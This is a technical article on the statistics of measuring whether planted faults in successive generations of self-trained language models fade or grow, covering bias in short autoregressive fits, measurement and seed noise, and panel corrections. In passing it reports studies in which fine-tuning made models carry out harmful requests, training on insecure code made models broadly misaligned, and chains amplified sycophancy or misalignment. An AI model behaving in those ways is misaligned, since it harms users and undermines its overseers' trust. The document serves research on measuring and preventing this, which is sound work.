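In the bottom row, which matters most for alignment, a fault that takes 69 rounds to halve appears, on average, to halve in less than 1.5 rounds.

Measurement noise lowers the fitted multiplier further. If chance inflates one score, the next will usually be lower, and the fit again interprets the fall as correction. Zhang and Yi (2020), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Error-Contaminated Time Series Data under Autoregressive Models*, derived the size of this effect for their work on Covid-19 death rates. For a lineage that has settled around its long-run level, the fit approaches the true multiplier times

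*variance of the true error / (variance of the true error + variance of the measurement noise)*

The variance of the true error is the process variance divided by 1 − *a²*. With *a* = 0.8, process noise of 3 points and measurement noise of 4 points, as in the earlier table of noisy lineages, this variance is 9/0.36 = 25. The factor is therefore 25/(25 + 16) = 25/41, and the fitted multiplier tends to 0.8 × 25/41 ≈ 0.49. Unlike Kendall's bias, this bias does not fade as the lineage gets longer.

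Zhang and Yi also analysed measurement errors proportional to the true value. If the same lineage has a long-run level of 10 points and a typical measurement error of 40 per cent, the fit tends to 0.44.

Choosing the starting model by its score can also create a false fall. Suppose a team tests ten candidates that all have a true error of 10 points, with measurement noise of 4 points, and picks the one with the highest measured error. That measurement will average about 16.2. If the fault is stable, the next generation will average 10, an apparent multiplier of 0.62 for the first round. Over six scores, the log slope will give an apparent multiplier of about 0.93. This effect is called regression to the mean. The team can avoid it by testing the chosen model again and discarding the score used to select it. Picking the candidate with the lowest measured error would produce a false rise instead.

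### Where Kendall's formula fails

Kendall's formula is an approximation for long series with a multiplier below 1. For five rounds and *a* = 0.8, it predicts a bias of −0.68, which gives an average fit of 0.12. The formula's accuracy depends on where the lineage starts. Kiviet and Phillips ran their simulations from the long-run level, but a model with a planted fault starts well above it, and its long fall gives a much clearer signal than random movement around that level.

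Suppose the lineage starts 10 points above its floor, process noise is 1 point and there is no measurement noise. An approximation that holds when noise is small compared with the starting distance gives a bias of about −0.06. Subtracting Kendall's bias of −0.68 from the fit would then raise the estimate to about 1.4 and make a shrinking fault appear to be growing.

Kendall's formula is no better for growing errors. If an error starts at 10 points and grows by 20 per cent a round, again with 1 point of process noise, the formula gives a bias of −0.92, when the true bias is about −0.01. An analyst therefore needs to know how far the lineage started from its floor, relative to the noise, before applying any standard correction.

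### Log fits near the baseline

Log fits can have the opposite bias and make correction look slower than it is. If the true floor is above zero, the error flattens out as it approaches the floor, and a straight line fitted to the logarithms has too shallow a slope. In the earlier illustration with *a* = 0.8 and a floor of 10, the lineage that falls from 30 to 16.6 has a log slope equivalent to a multiplier of 0.89. The lineage that rises from 4 to 8.0 has one equivalent to 1.14, so a log fit indicates growth even though the process is contracting.

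Subtracting the right baseline removes this bias. Suppose a control lineage shows that 5 points of each score in the six-score example come from ordinary fine-tuning. Subtracting them leaves 19 for the first score and 5 for the last, and the per-generation ratio estimated from those endpoints falls from 0.84 to 0.77.

Dropping the scores that fall to zero or below after subtraction pushes the estimated multiplier of a shrinking error towards 1. If the true error is 1 point and measurement noise is 2 points, about three scores in ten are negative. The rest have a mean of 2.0 and a geometric mean of 1.4, both above the true error. Replacing each negative score with a small positive number doesn't fix this, because the slope then depends on the number chosen.

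The natural alternative is to keep the raw scores and fit a curve with both a rate and a floor:

*yₜ = floor + (start − floor)·aᵗ*

In *Anchored or Drifting*, Łapacz and Pawlak (2026) describe a related process in the same way. They give a fixed model a picture or a passage of text, repeatedly feed its output back as the next input, and measure how far the result has moved from the original. The distance rises and then flattens, and they summarise it with a contraction rate and a "drift floor". They do this to detect whether a sample was in the model's training data, since training samples change less than new ones. They do not retrain the model, and the distance does not measure alignment, so the experiment is not evidence about lineages.

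The mathematics is nevertheless the same as for a correction loop. Łapacz and Pawlak prove that, near a memorised training sample, the expected distance from that sample after *t* steps is at most

*λᵗ·d₀ + ε·(1 − λᵗ)/(1 − λ)*

Here *d₀* is the starting distance, *λ* is the contraction rate and *ε* is the error that each step adds. The limit, or floor, is *ε*/(1 − *λ*), which matches *b*/(1 − *a*). Changing how much of the sample the model regenerates at each step also changes the rate. Up to a point, regenerating more speeds up contraction but raises the floor. A more aggressive correction recipe could have the same trade-off if it repairs more faults but also breaks more sound behaviour, which is one reason to report the rate and the floor together.

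Six scores say little about either. For the series 24, 15, 17, 11, 12, 10, the best curve has a multiplier of 0.55 and a floor of 10.0, and the squared differences between curve and scores add up to 17. A multiplier of 0.80 with a floor of 3.3 gives 23, and 0.84 with a floor of zero gives 24. Those differences are far too small to rule out either alternative. Yet the first curve says that correction is almost finished, and the last says that the fault will disappear. (Choosing between curve shapes is a problem of extrapolation and needs evidence beyond the fit.)

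### Separating the two noises

A state-space model can distinguish process noise from measurement noise because only measurement noise correlates neighbouring changes in the score. On the log scale, the variance of a change is *σ²* + 2*s²*, where *σ²* is the process variance and *s²* is the measurement variance. Neighbouring changes have a covariance of −*s²*, because a score that is measured too high makes the change before it too large and the change after it too small.

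In the six-score example, the changes are −0.47, +0.13, −0.44, +0.09 and −0.18. They alternate around their average, which is why the fit put process noise at zero. But five changes give only four neighbouring pairs in which to see that pattern. Under restricted maximum likelihood, a standard method that allows for the trend being estimated from the same data, the scores are only 2.2 times as probable with measurement noise alone as with process noise alone. The estimate of zero therefore reflects a lack of information and does not show that training is free of randomness.

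Longer series can have the same problem. Auger-Méthé, Field and colleagues (2016), in *State-space models’ dirty little secrets*, simulated series of 100 observations from a model with a true multiplier of 0.7 and a floor of zero. They simulated 200 series at each of seven levels of process noise and gave the fitting program the correct starting value. Even so, in 29.6 per cent of cases the estimates of the hidden states were at least 50 per cent less accurate than estimates made with the true parameters. Many estimates of the multiplier or the measurement noise were close to zero. Some of the curves showing how well different parameter values explained the data were flat, and others had two peaks.

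The problem was worst when measurement noise exceeded process noise, which is when an analyst most needs to separate the two. Series of 500 observations reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

The group had first noticed the fault in tracking data from 15 polar bears. For three of them, the model estimated almost no error in the sea-ice measurements, even though they had used the same ice as the others. A fit to model lineages is similarly suspect if it estimates no measurement noise for one lineage and a lot for another that was tested with the same questions.

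These results are consistent with the good performance that Humbert and colleagues reported. In their model the multiplier is an average change in the logarithm, which is comparatively easy to estimate, like the slope of a line. In the model that Auger-Méthé and colleagues tested, the multiplier links one hidden error to the next, and that link has to be inferred from noisy data. A lineage with a floor poses this harder problem. Humbert and colleagues put the bare minimum for a state-space fit at four data points, against three for the simpler methods, and regarded five points spread over a ten-year series as a practical minimum under the conditions they studied. Six scores from five rounds exceed the four-point minimum but, if a round counts as a year, cover only half the ten-year span.

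Supplying the size of the measurement noise helps considerably. When Auger-Méthé and colleagues fixed it at its true value, the share of bad fits fell from 29.6 to 5.0 per cent. In the six-score example, suppose repeated tests show that *s* is 0.10, about what 570 independent answers would give at a rate of 15 per cent. Measurement noise of that size does not easily explain the scatter in the scores, so the best estimate of *σ* rises from zero to 0.18. The multiplier barely moves, to 0.85, but its interval widens to 0.72 to 1.00, so the finding of self-correction, which had looked firm, becomes borderline. Even this wider interval ignores the uncertainty in *σ*.

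### Correcting the estimates

The most direct way to estimate *s* is to test each generation at least twice and keep the scores separate. Because the model does not change between tests, half the average squared difference between two log scores of the same model estimates *s²*. *Replicated sampling increases efficiency in monitoring biological populations* (Dennis, Ponciano and Taper, 2010) showed that such repeats make it much easier to separate the two noises, and that merging the repeats into one number, a common practice in wildlife surveys, discards much of the information that separates them.

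Repeats cannot replace further rounds, however. See and Holmes (2015), in *Reducing bias and improving precision in species extinction forecasts*, simulated series of 5 to 60 time steps with 15 to 90 observations in total. Estimates of the trend became more precise as the series got longer, but extra observations made almost no difference to them and mainly improved the estimate of measurement noise. Their shortest series already had three observations at each step, so a lineage with a single small test per generation may gain more from repeats than their results suggest.

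If a control lineage supplies the floor, the analyst can reduce the bias of an AR(1) fit by subtracting the floor and forcing the line through the origin. The standard approximation for the bias then shrinks from −(1 + 3*a*)/*T* to −2*a*/*T*, or from −0.37 to −0.18 at *a* = 0.9 and ten rounds. This depends on a reliable control, because subtracting too low a floor pushes the estimate towards 1, as it does in a log fit.

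If the floor is unknown, the analyst can add Kendall's estimated bias back to the fit, which gives *â* + (1 + 3*â*)/*T*. *Predictive Regressions* (Amihud and Hurvich, 2002), a paper on forecasting stock returns, applies the correction a second time, using the corrected multiplier to recalculate the bias. Repeating this indefinitely leads to (*Tâ* + 1)/(*T* − 3), a version that several earlier economists used. Applied to the fitted 0.25 from the six-score example, the three versions give 0.60, 0.82 and 1.13. Five rounds are therefore too few for this formula, because its result can indicate that the error shrinks quickly, shrinks slowly or grows, depending on how many times the analyst applies it.

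The correction is more useful with ten rounds. In the simulations by Kiviet and Phillips, applying it once removed roughly 60 per cent of the bias but made the estimates more variable. The average squared error fell by 28 per cent when the true multiplier was 0.9, but rose by 34 per cent when it was 0.2. The correction is therefore worth using for faults that fade slowly, where the bias does the most harm.

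Simulation can correct the bias without a formula. Sørbye, Nicolau and Rue (2020), in *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes*, simulated 10,000 series for each of 191 true multipliers between −0.95 and 0.95, fitted every series, and derived a curve that converts a fitted value into a corrected one. They did this for each series length from 10 to 50 observations. At 15 observations, the correction moves fitted values above 0.5 close to 1. It reduced the average bias from −0.080 to −0.0015 but raised the typical error slightly, from 0.263 to 0.286, because the corrected estimates varied more. At 30 observations, it hardly raised the typical error.

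Their ready-made curves do not suit most lineages. They start at ten observations, assume the series has settled around a long-run level, and leave out measurement noise. They also never return a multiplier above 1, so they cannot show that an error is growing.

A team can instead run its own version of the simulation, generating lineages with the actual starting error, number of rounds and estimated noise, for true multipliers from perhaps 0.5 to 1.5. It then applies the same fitting method to each lineage. The interval consists of the multipliers that often produce a fit like the observed one. This method accounts for a displaced start, a growing error and measurement noise together. Its weakness is that the team has to take *σ* from other evidence or vary it over a plausible range.

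Bayesian methods let the analyst include such evidence as a prior, a probability distribution for a quantity before seeing the scores. A prior for *s* based on repeated tests is easy to defend. Vague priors are riskier because they can hide the lack of information. When Auger-Méthé and colleagues refitted their simulated series with Bayesian software and broad priors, the estimates were still biased, even though the warning signs mostly disappeared. No estimates were stuck at zero, and most distributions had a single peak.

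The result also depends on the prior for the multiplier. A prior for ln *a* centred on zero favours neither shrinkage nor growth. If its standard deviation is 0.2, the earlier six scores with *s* = 0.10 and *σ* = 0.18 give a 4 per cent probability that the error is growing. If its standard deviation is 0.05, which reflects a strong expectation that faults hardly change from round to round, the probability is 16 per cent. Both priors are defensible for a new training recipe, so a team with one short lineage should report the result under each.

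## How much the random seed changes the outcome

One short lineage reveals little about process noise, but a team can observe it directly by retraining with the same recipe and a new seed. Researchers often skip this step because training costs far more than testing. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) bases most of its results on a single trained model, but checks one case by repeating the final fine-tuning several times from the same parent. *SHARD* (2026), which proposes a safety training method, instead samples five new answers to each of 50 prompts from one trained model. The paper acknowledges that this does not replace retraining, since new answers from the same model show only measurement noise.

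### Variation after one round of fine-tuning

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned open models to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times on identical data, changing only the seed, which set the initial values of the added weights and the order of the examples. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same reasoning test. The 7.7-point gap was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

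The standard deviation of those three scores is 4.4 points, but its 95 per cent interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points, which is too wide to make 4.4 a reliable value for process noise. With three seeds, the true standard deviation can plausibly be anything from about half to six times the estimate. With five seeds, the range is still 0.6 to 2.9 times.

Suppose a fault of about 24 points has process noise of the same relative size in each of five rounds. If the noise is at the low end of the interval, the 95 per cent limits for the multiplier are 9 per cent either side of the estimate. If it is at the high end, they are a factor of 2.7 either side, which would rule out almost nothing. The interval also assumes that scores are normally distributed, but two scores near 76 and one near 69 could equally come from a recipe that usually works and occasionally fails. Three runs are too few to distinguish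 between these possibilities.

Seed variance also depends on what is measured. The same three Greek models wrote reasoning of similar length, with medians of 132 to 152 words, but the share of answers missing the requested final line ranged from 3 to 41 per cent. A team therefore can't assume that alignment error has the same standard deviation as an accuracy benchmark.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how the seed affects safety. They fine-tuned two small open models on two harmless sets of instructions, with five seeds for each combination, and counted how many of 440 harmful requests each model carried out. The widest gap among about 40 comparisons came after four passes through the data, when Llama-3.2-1B's harmfulness rate ranged from 73 to 82 per cent depending on the seed. Sampling noise alone would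 typically put at most 4.6 points between the highest and lowest of five such rates. The seed probably explains some of the rest, but the widest of many gaps tends to be partly due to luck. Fine-tuning made these open models more harmful in every case, so the direction of the effect was more dependable than its size.

Fraser and colleagues also trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, which is equivalent to one round of a lineage. The model ended up only slightly more harmful than it was originally, and on one set of questions it was less harmful after the first pass. The new human-written answers increased harmfulness far more than fine-tuning itself did.

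The random seed can change whether a study classifies a model as misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code, with two seeds each, and compared them with the same models trained on secure code. Two models became broadly misaligned with both seeds and three with only one. For Llama-3.1-70B, the insecure code lowered the alignment score by 0.99 points out of ten with one seed and by 2.06 with the other, and only the second result was statistically significant. Each test compared hundreds of answers from one pair of trained models, so a significant result shows that those two models differ, but not that repeating the training with another seed would produce the difference again.

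Two runs can also get the same score but make different mistakes. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, trained RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller language model, with five seeds. On a test of word meanings, accuracy averaged 68 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, but two models trained with different seeds disagreed on about one question in five. Two lineages with equal error rates may likewise have different faults.

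All these studies kept the training data fixed when they changed the seed. Even in the self-training experiment, where the model had written the data, each seed's run used the same answers. In a lineage, a new seed also changes the examples each model writes for the next, so process noise may well be larger.

### Seven traits and three kinds of training

Roe and colleagues provide much of the evidence on seed effects over several rounds. They planted seven traits: a mystical, effusive tone ("bliss"), superstitious optimism ("lucky"), hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and misalignment, for which they used examples of risky financial advice. GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 prompts per trait on a scale of 1 to 100. The experiments covered more than 1,000 models and three kinds of training.

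In supervised fine-tuning, the starting model learned a trait from a small set of examples and then answered questions about personal dilemmas. A fresh copy of the original model trained on those answers, and the process repeated. In these restarted chains, traits mostly held steady or faded. The bliss trait stayed roughly level with 250 or 1,000 answers per round, and it lasted 20 rounds in some chains. Traits grew only in scattered settings. Luckiness grew when the starting model had seen 24 examples and each round used 30 or 40 answers, but with 26 examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth round.

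Roe and colleagues describe this as sensitivity to the amount of data, but it could also be sensitivity to the seed. Two extra examples produce a different starting model, which writes different answers, so a small change in the data has much the same effect as a new seed. A sweep with one chain at each setting can't separate the two explanations.

Document training used the same restarted procedure, but the models wrote free-form documents instead of answers. Only 12 of 270 chains showed growth: five for bliss, five for pessimism about Nvidia and two for misalignment. In Qwen3-32B, misalignment grew with 30 documents per round but not with 50.

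The third method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred response in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely. After the first round, the preferred responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model. In continued chains, bliss and luckiness grew across a wide range of settings, in some runs until they reached an extreme. Misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment hardly at all. In restarted chains, growth occurred only with a constant learning rate and a large data set in each round, and even then it stopped after the second round.

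Carrying the weights forward does not seem to be enough to cause growth. Continued document training produced no growth, and in supervised fine-tuning, continued chains behaved much like restarted ones. Each round of continued DPO pushes the weights away from the original model, and the weights keep the effect of each push. The push acts like a positive *b*, so reliable growth under DPO does not require a multiplier above 1.

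Growth usually came with worse text. Under supervised fine-tuning, the answers of one "lucky" chain became little more than repeated emojis, which the judge scored as close to maximum luckiness. Models trained with continued DPO stayed more coherent but wrote much shorter sentences.

### Rerunning the chains that grew

Roe and colleagues then tested whether growth would recur. They took supervised chains that had grown and ran each one ten more times with the same settings but new seeds. One set of reruns kept the original starting model, and another retrained it. The table adds exact 95 per cent intervals, calculated from the published counts, for the chance that growth recurs with the original starting model.

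| Trait and type of chain | Growth with original starting model | 95% interval | Growth with retrained starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luckiness, restarted | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% | 0 of 10 |
| Sycophancy, restarted | 5 of 10 | 19 to 81% | 0 of 10 |
| Hopelessness, restarted | 8 of 10 | 44 to 97% | 0 of 10 |
| Hopelessness, continued | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% | 0 of 10 |

Seeing no growth in ten reruns is still compatible with growth in about one run in four. If growth has probability *p* in each run, the probability of seeing none in ten is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which falls to 5 per cent at *p* = 0.26. The table gives an upper limit of 31 per cent because it uses a two-sided interval, which puts only 2.5 per cent at each end. The original chain can't count as an eleventh run because Roe and colleagues chose it for having grown.

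The counts support some differences. If luckiness and sycophancy had the same chance of growing again, a split as uneven as 0 and 5 would occur only about 3 per cent of the time. Sycophancy and hopelessness also grew again too often for their original rises to be measurement noise.

Across all the reruns, growth recurred in 43 of 170 chains with the original starting model, or 25 per cent. Treating the chains as independent gives an interval of 19 to 32 per cent, but this is too narrow because the chains came in groups of ten with the same settings. The average also hides a large difference between traits. Hopelessness accounts for 36 of the 43 cases, from 60 chains, while the other traits together grew in 7 of 110. (Statistical models for several lineages can estimate such differences without pooling everything or treating each group separately.)

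With starting models retrained from new seeds, growth recurred in only 1 of 170 chains. Many of these chains started without the trait, so the result does not show that new seeds turned growth into decay. Roe and colleagues had set the size of the first training set by searching for the smallest number of examples that pushed the trait score past a given threshold. For hopelessness, 14 examples reached the 5 per cent threshold, 16 reached the 40 per cent threshold, and 18 took the score past 80 per cent. This search favours runs in which the seed happened to help. With a new seed, the same 16 examples often failed to produce the trait, and the score stayed near its ordinary level in every round.

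Those chains show that training on 16 examples does not reliably instill hopelessness. They provide almost no information about the multiplier *a*, because an error near zero stays near zero whether *a* is 0.8 or 1.2. It would be more informative to retrain the starting model until it shows hopelessness at roughly the original strength, then follow the chain from there and report the failed attempts separately.

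The right kind of rerun depends on what a team has to decide. If it already has a starting model and wants to know whether to train successors from it, it should keep that model and change the later seeds. If it is judging a recipe that others will run from scratch, it should retrain everything, because changing only the later seeds would leave out training the starting model, the step that seems to have mattered most here.

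The sycophancy result also shows that averaging across chains can be misleading. If five chains have a multiplier of 1.2 and five have 0.8, the average is 1.0, even though no chain has that multiplier.

### A rise of 15 points in any late round

Roe and colleagues counted a chain as growing if

*the highest score from round 4 onwards − the starting score ≥ 15*

Roe and colleagues chose 15 points to stay above the noise in the judge's scores. In a summary of the paper, they describe the rise as "sustained past cycle 4", but the formula requires only one high score in round 5, even if the trait has disappeared by round 6.

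When a rule tests the highest score from several late rounds, longer chains produce more false alarms. Suppose a trait never changes and each score has independent measurement noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. A single late round chosen in advance scores at least 15 points above the start in 1.7 per cent of chains. The highest score from rounds 4 to 6 reaches that threshold in 4.4 per cent of chains, and the highest from rounds 4 to 20 does so in 14 per cent.

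The middle figure happens to equal the share of document chains that grew, 12 of 270. At that noise level, the published rate alone could not show that any of the 12 rises was real. But growth appeared again in several cases when Roe and colleagues varied the batch size and learning rate, which suggests that some were. Most chains also decayed, and noise is less likely to make a decaying trait look like a growing one than a constant trait.

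Process noise can trigger the rule too. With a multiplier of 1 and process noise of 5 points per round, a chain follows a random walk. The chance that it is at least 15 points above its start is 7 per cent in round 4 and 25 per cent in round 20. Such a rise is real for that chain, but it doesn't help predict what the next chain will do.

The retrained chains give a rough check on false alarms. Many of them never had the trait and only one of 170 passed the test, so false alarms seem rare for scores near the bottom of the scale. They could be more common in the middle, where a model may show the trait in one answer and not in the next.

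The same 15-point rise also implies different growth rates depending on where the chain starts. Over four rounds, a rise from 20 to 35 implies a multiplier of 1.15 per round, while a rise from 60 to 75 implies 1.06. A chain that starts above 85 can't pass because it has fewer than 15 points left to rise.

False alarms don't weaken the finding that growth was rare outside continued DPO, since any false alarms would mean that true growth was even rarer. They matter more for anyone trying to explain the particular chains that passed. A better rule would name the final round in advance, or average the last few rounds, and compare the result with a second test of the starting model. Running the same rule on control chains without a planted trait would measure its false-alarm rate directly.

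### Noise that repeats in every generation

So far, we have assumed that each generation brings new random shocks. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) shows what can happen when it does not. The study ran restarted chains with eight open models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each generation, a model continued 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs, a filter kept 2,100 of the texts, and a fresh copy of the base model trained on them. The study measured diversity as the number of distinct four-word phrases divided by the total number.

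Two chains of StableLM-2-1.6B differed in one line of code. One used seed 42 in every generation, and its diversity fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three rounds. The other changed the seed each generation and finished at 0.95.

The cause is how vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, makes random choices. To pick the next token (a word or part of a word), it draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary, divides each token's probability by its number, and picks the token with the largest result. A smaller number therefore makes a token more likely to be picked. The numbers follow an exponential distribution, so each token is picked with exactly its own probability. But if a batch of requests shares a single seed, every request gets the same numbers at the same position in the text.

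The feedback then has three steps:

1. A token with a lucky draw at a given position wins in many unrelated texts. In one batch of 800, the word "in" appeared at the same position in 262 texts, when about 5 would be normal.
2. The next model trains on those texts, so it gives the token a higher probability.
3. The old seed brings back the same lucky draw. The token now wins in even more texts, and the following model learns it more strongly.

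Liu and Han give a formula for the first step. If a token has probability *p* in every request and its shared draw is *x*, it appears in about this share of the texts:

*share = exp(−x(1 − p)/p)*

A token with a probability of 5 per cent and a draw of 0.051, which is luckier than 95 per cent of draws, appears in 38 per cent of the texts. If, for illustration, each round of training closes half the gap between the token's old probability and its share of the texts, reusing the same draw raises the probability from 5 per cent to 21, 52 and then 74 per cent over three rounds. With a new draw each round, the expected probability stays at 5 per cent because good and bad luck cancel on average.

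Liu and Han used four seed rules to separate the effect of sharing seeds from the effect of repeating them. The table gives diversity at the start and after three rounds.

| Seed rule | Shared across requests | Repeated each generation | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed: one seed throughout | yes | yes | 0.981 → 0.152 | 0.983 → 0.051 |
| Fresh: one new seed per generation | yes | no | 0.981 → 0.955 | 0.983 → 0.981 |
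| Fixed per request: each request keeps its own seed | no | yes | 0.999 → 0.998 | 0.999 → 0.999 |
| Independent: a new seed for every request and generation | no | no | 0.999 → 0.999 | 0.999 → 1.000 |

Only the combination caused the collapse. Seven of the eight models fell to between 0.045 and 0.38 under the replayed rule, but all seven stayed at 0.98 or above with independent seeds. One meaningless phrase, "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions", appeared in 2 of 800 texts at the start, then in 16, 577 and finally all 800. It spread by an average factor of 7.4 per round, although nothing in the base model made it more likely. Another phrase was the most common after the first round and reached 26 per cent of texts after the second, then almost vanished.

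If the same process noise were replayed every round in a model of alignment error, it would no longer average to zero and would instead add a constant amount to the error each round. For example, suppose the initial error is 10 points, *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0, and the same shock of +3 points returns every round. The error goes 10, 11, 11.8, 12.4, 13.0, 13.4. The endpoint ratio gives a multiplier of 1.06 per round, so a process that corrects a fifth of the error each round appears to make it grow.

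Running more lineages may not expose the effect of replaying the same random draws. When Liu and Han repeated the replayed chain with seed 43 throughout, the diversity of StableLM-2-1.6B again collapsed, to below 0.1. Diversity falls whichever phrase the draws favour, so every replayed lineage shows the same misleading decline. An alignment score might instead rise in one lineage and fall in another, depending on which answers the draws favoured, and an analyst could mistake that for large natural variation in the multiplier.

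That possibility is an extrapolation, because Liu and Han measured diversity, not alignment. The effect did not appear in the two models they tested at a lower sampling temperature of 0.7, which makes unlikely tokens rarer. They ran only one chain for most conditions. Even with independent seeds, three of the eight models became incoherent within three rounds, while their diversity scores stayed high.

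The damage also reaches the model's weights. Liu and Han took the third-generation model from the replayed chain and generated text with a separate seed for each request. Diversity recovered to 0.82, but the phrase that had filled every text still appeared in 46 per cent of the new texts. A team that discovers a replayed seed late can use this test to see how much of the change is in the weights, but changing the seed will not undo that part.

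Using a fresh shared seed for each generation only partly solves the problem. In longer chains that did this, one phrase grew from 3 to 15 per cent of texts between the fourth and eighth generations, and in another model the most common phrase jumped from 7 to 30 per cent in a single round. Liu and Han recommend giving each request its own seed, derived from the chain's seed, the generation and the request number. The run remains repeatable in principle, but small numerical differences made their own reruns with identical seeds differ by up to 0.017 in diversity.

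Liu and Han also found the risky pattern in the published code of an earlier experiment that repeatedly trained Gemma-2-27B on its own text. In the data released for one round, three quarters of the rows were texts that occurred 54 to 60 times, close to the 64 copies that one call to the program would produce. They do not claim to know how much this affected the results. A simple check on existing data is to measure how often answers to different prompts begin with the same three words. Before any training, the rate was 6 to 9 per cent for five of their models when requests shared a seed, and at most 0.3 per cent when each request had its own.

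## Combining several lineages

Several lineages with independent seeds show how much a recipe's results vary, and together they can estimate the multiplier more precisely than any one lineage. How much they improve the estimate depends on which training steps they share. Ten reruns from one starting model all inherit that model's peculiarities, so averaging the results won't remove the effect of those peculiarities.

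### Where the runs separate

| Point of separation | What differs between runs | Question answered |
|---|---|---|
| Before the starting model | every random step | What happens when someone runs this recipe from scratch? |
| After the starting model | all later rounds | What successors will this starting model have? |
| At a later generation | only the rounds after the split | Should training continue from the current model? |
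| Nowhere (one model, tested again) | the test alone | How noisy is the score? |

Roe and colleagues used both of the first two designs. Their document chains with other batch sizes and learning rates test the broader question of whether growth persists under small changes to the recipe, but they mix the effects of the settings and the seed.

Splitting one model into several successors is the most efficient way to measure process noise. After one round, half the average squared difference between two branches estimates the process variance plus the measurement variance, and repeated tests estimate the measurement variance separately. Splitting again at a generation with a much lower error shows whether the process noise shrinks along with the error, as a model of the error's logarithm assumes.

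### One floor or many

An analyst with several lineages can fit the equation *eₜ₊₁ = a·eₜ + b* to all of them at once, using the same *a* and *b* throughout. This works if the lineages differ only by chance. If some have higher floors than others, the fit overestimates the multiplier *a*, because error that stays near a high floor looks like error that is never corrected.

The usual remedy is to keep the same *a* for all lineages but give each its own constant *bᵢ*, and so its own long-run level. Economists do this with panel data, which follow many firms or households over a few years. However, this biases the estimate of *a* in the opposite direction. The tutorial *Dynamic Panel Data Models in Python* fits both versions to employment at 140 British manufacturers between 1976 and 1984. The estimated share of a firm's employment that carries over to the next year is 0.96 with one constant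 for all firms and 0.63 with a constant for each firm. For a fault in a model, those would be half-lives of 18 rounds and 1.5 rounds.

A hierarchical model is a third option that lets the multiplier differ between lineages and estimates both its average and its spread.

### Nickell's bias

Nickell (1981), in *Biases in Dynamic Models with Fixed Effects*, worked out how far separate constants pull the estimate down. The shortest case has three scores per lineage, and therefore two transitions:

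*e₁ = a·e₀ + bᵢ + w₁*

*e₂ = a·e₁ + bᵢ + w₂*

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes the constant:

*e₂ − e₁ = a·(e₁ − e₀) + (w₂ − w₁)*

With two transitions, fitting a separate constant for each lineage is the same as regressing the second change on the first. But the shock *w₁* is in both. If it happens to be large, it raises the first change and lowers the second, and the fit takes the drop for correction. The resulting error in the multiplier is

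*average of (e₁ − e₀)(w₂ − w₁) / average of (e₁ − e₀)²*

Let *V* be the process variance. The numerator averages −*V*, because *e₁* contains *w₁* and nothing else in the product has a nonzero average. For lineages that fluctuate around their long-run levels, the denominator averages 2*V*/(1 + *a*), as the course exercises *Dynamic Linear Panel Data* show step by step. The bias is therefore

*−(1 + a)/2*

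At *a* = 0.8 the bias is −0.9, so the fitted value averages −0.1. For longer series the bias is roughly −(1 + *a*)/(*T* − 1), where *T* is the number of transitions. At *a* = 0.8, Nickell's full formula gives a bias of −0.43 for five rounds and −0.22 for ten.

Adding lineages does not remove the bias, because none of these expressions depends on the number of lineages. Extra lineages bring both averages closer to their expected values, but the ratio of those expected values is wrong, so the confidence interval narrows around the wrong answer. With ten rounds and *a* = 0.8, going from 5 lineages to 50 cuts the standard error from about 0.08 to 0.03, by the usual approximation for long series, while the fit stays near 0.58. Chudik, Pesaran and Yang (2016) warn that tests based on such fits mislead unless the number of units is small enough relative to the number of periods. *Nickell Bias in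 Panel Local Projection* (Mei, Sheng and Shi, 2023) reports a simulation of a related regression with 50 units and 120 periods, in which nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true value as little as 30 to 40 per cent of the time.

The bias disappears if the analyst knows the long-run level, or floor. The fit's error then depends on the product of each score's distance from the floor and the shock that follows it, which averages zero because the shock hasn't happened yet when the score arises. Kendall's bias for a single lineage, −(1 + 3*a*)/*T*, has two parts. About (1 + *a*)/*T* of it comes from estimating the floor, and the other 2*a*/*T* comes from dividing one noisy quantity by another. Averaging the multipliers from separate AR(1) fits leaves both parts in place. Pooling many lineages in one regression removes the part that comes from division, so only the part from estimating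 the floor remains, unless the floor is known.

A planted fault reduces the bias as well. Suppose every lineage starts a distance *d* above its floor. The first change then includes a predictable fall of (1 − *a*)*d*, and the bias with two transitions becomes

*−V / (V + (1 − a)²d²)*

For *a* = 0.8 and a start 10 points above the floor, this is −0.20 when process noise is 1 point and −0.69 when it is 3 points.

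### Correcting it

*Back to Feedback* (Bonhomme, 2026) reviews the standard corrections. The simplest adds an estimate of the bias, (1 + *â*)/*T*, to the fitted multiplier *â*. When the true multiplier is 0.8, this raises the average estimate from 0.37 to 0.65 for five rounds and from 0.58 to 0.74 for ten. The correction is meant only for fairly long series.

Mei and colleagues recommend the split-panel jackknife, which fits the multiplier to all the rounds and then to each half separately:

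*corrected â = 2·(fit to all rounds) − (average of the two half fits)*

An estimate from half as many rounds has about twice the bias, so the subtraction cancels most of it. In the ten-round case, the jackknife gives 0.79, which is almost exactly right. *xtlp* (2026), a paper on software for panel regressions, reports that the jackknife's intervals also have close to the intended coverage. However, the calculation assumes that both halves behave alike. When a planted fault fades, most of the decline happens in the first half, and the bias in the halves is no longer about twice the bias in the whole. Five rounds are too few to split in any case.

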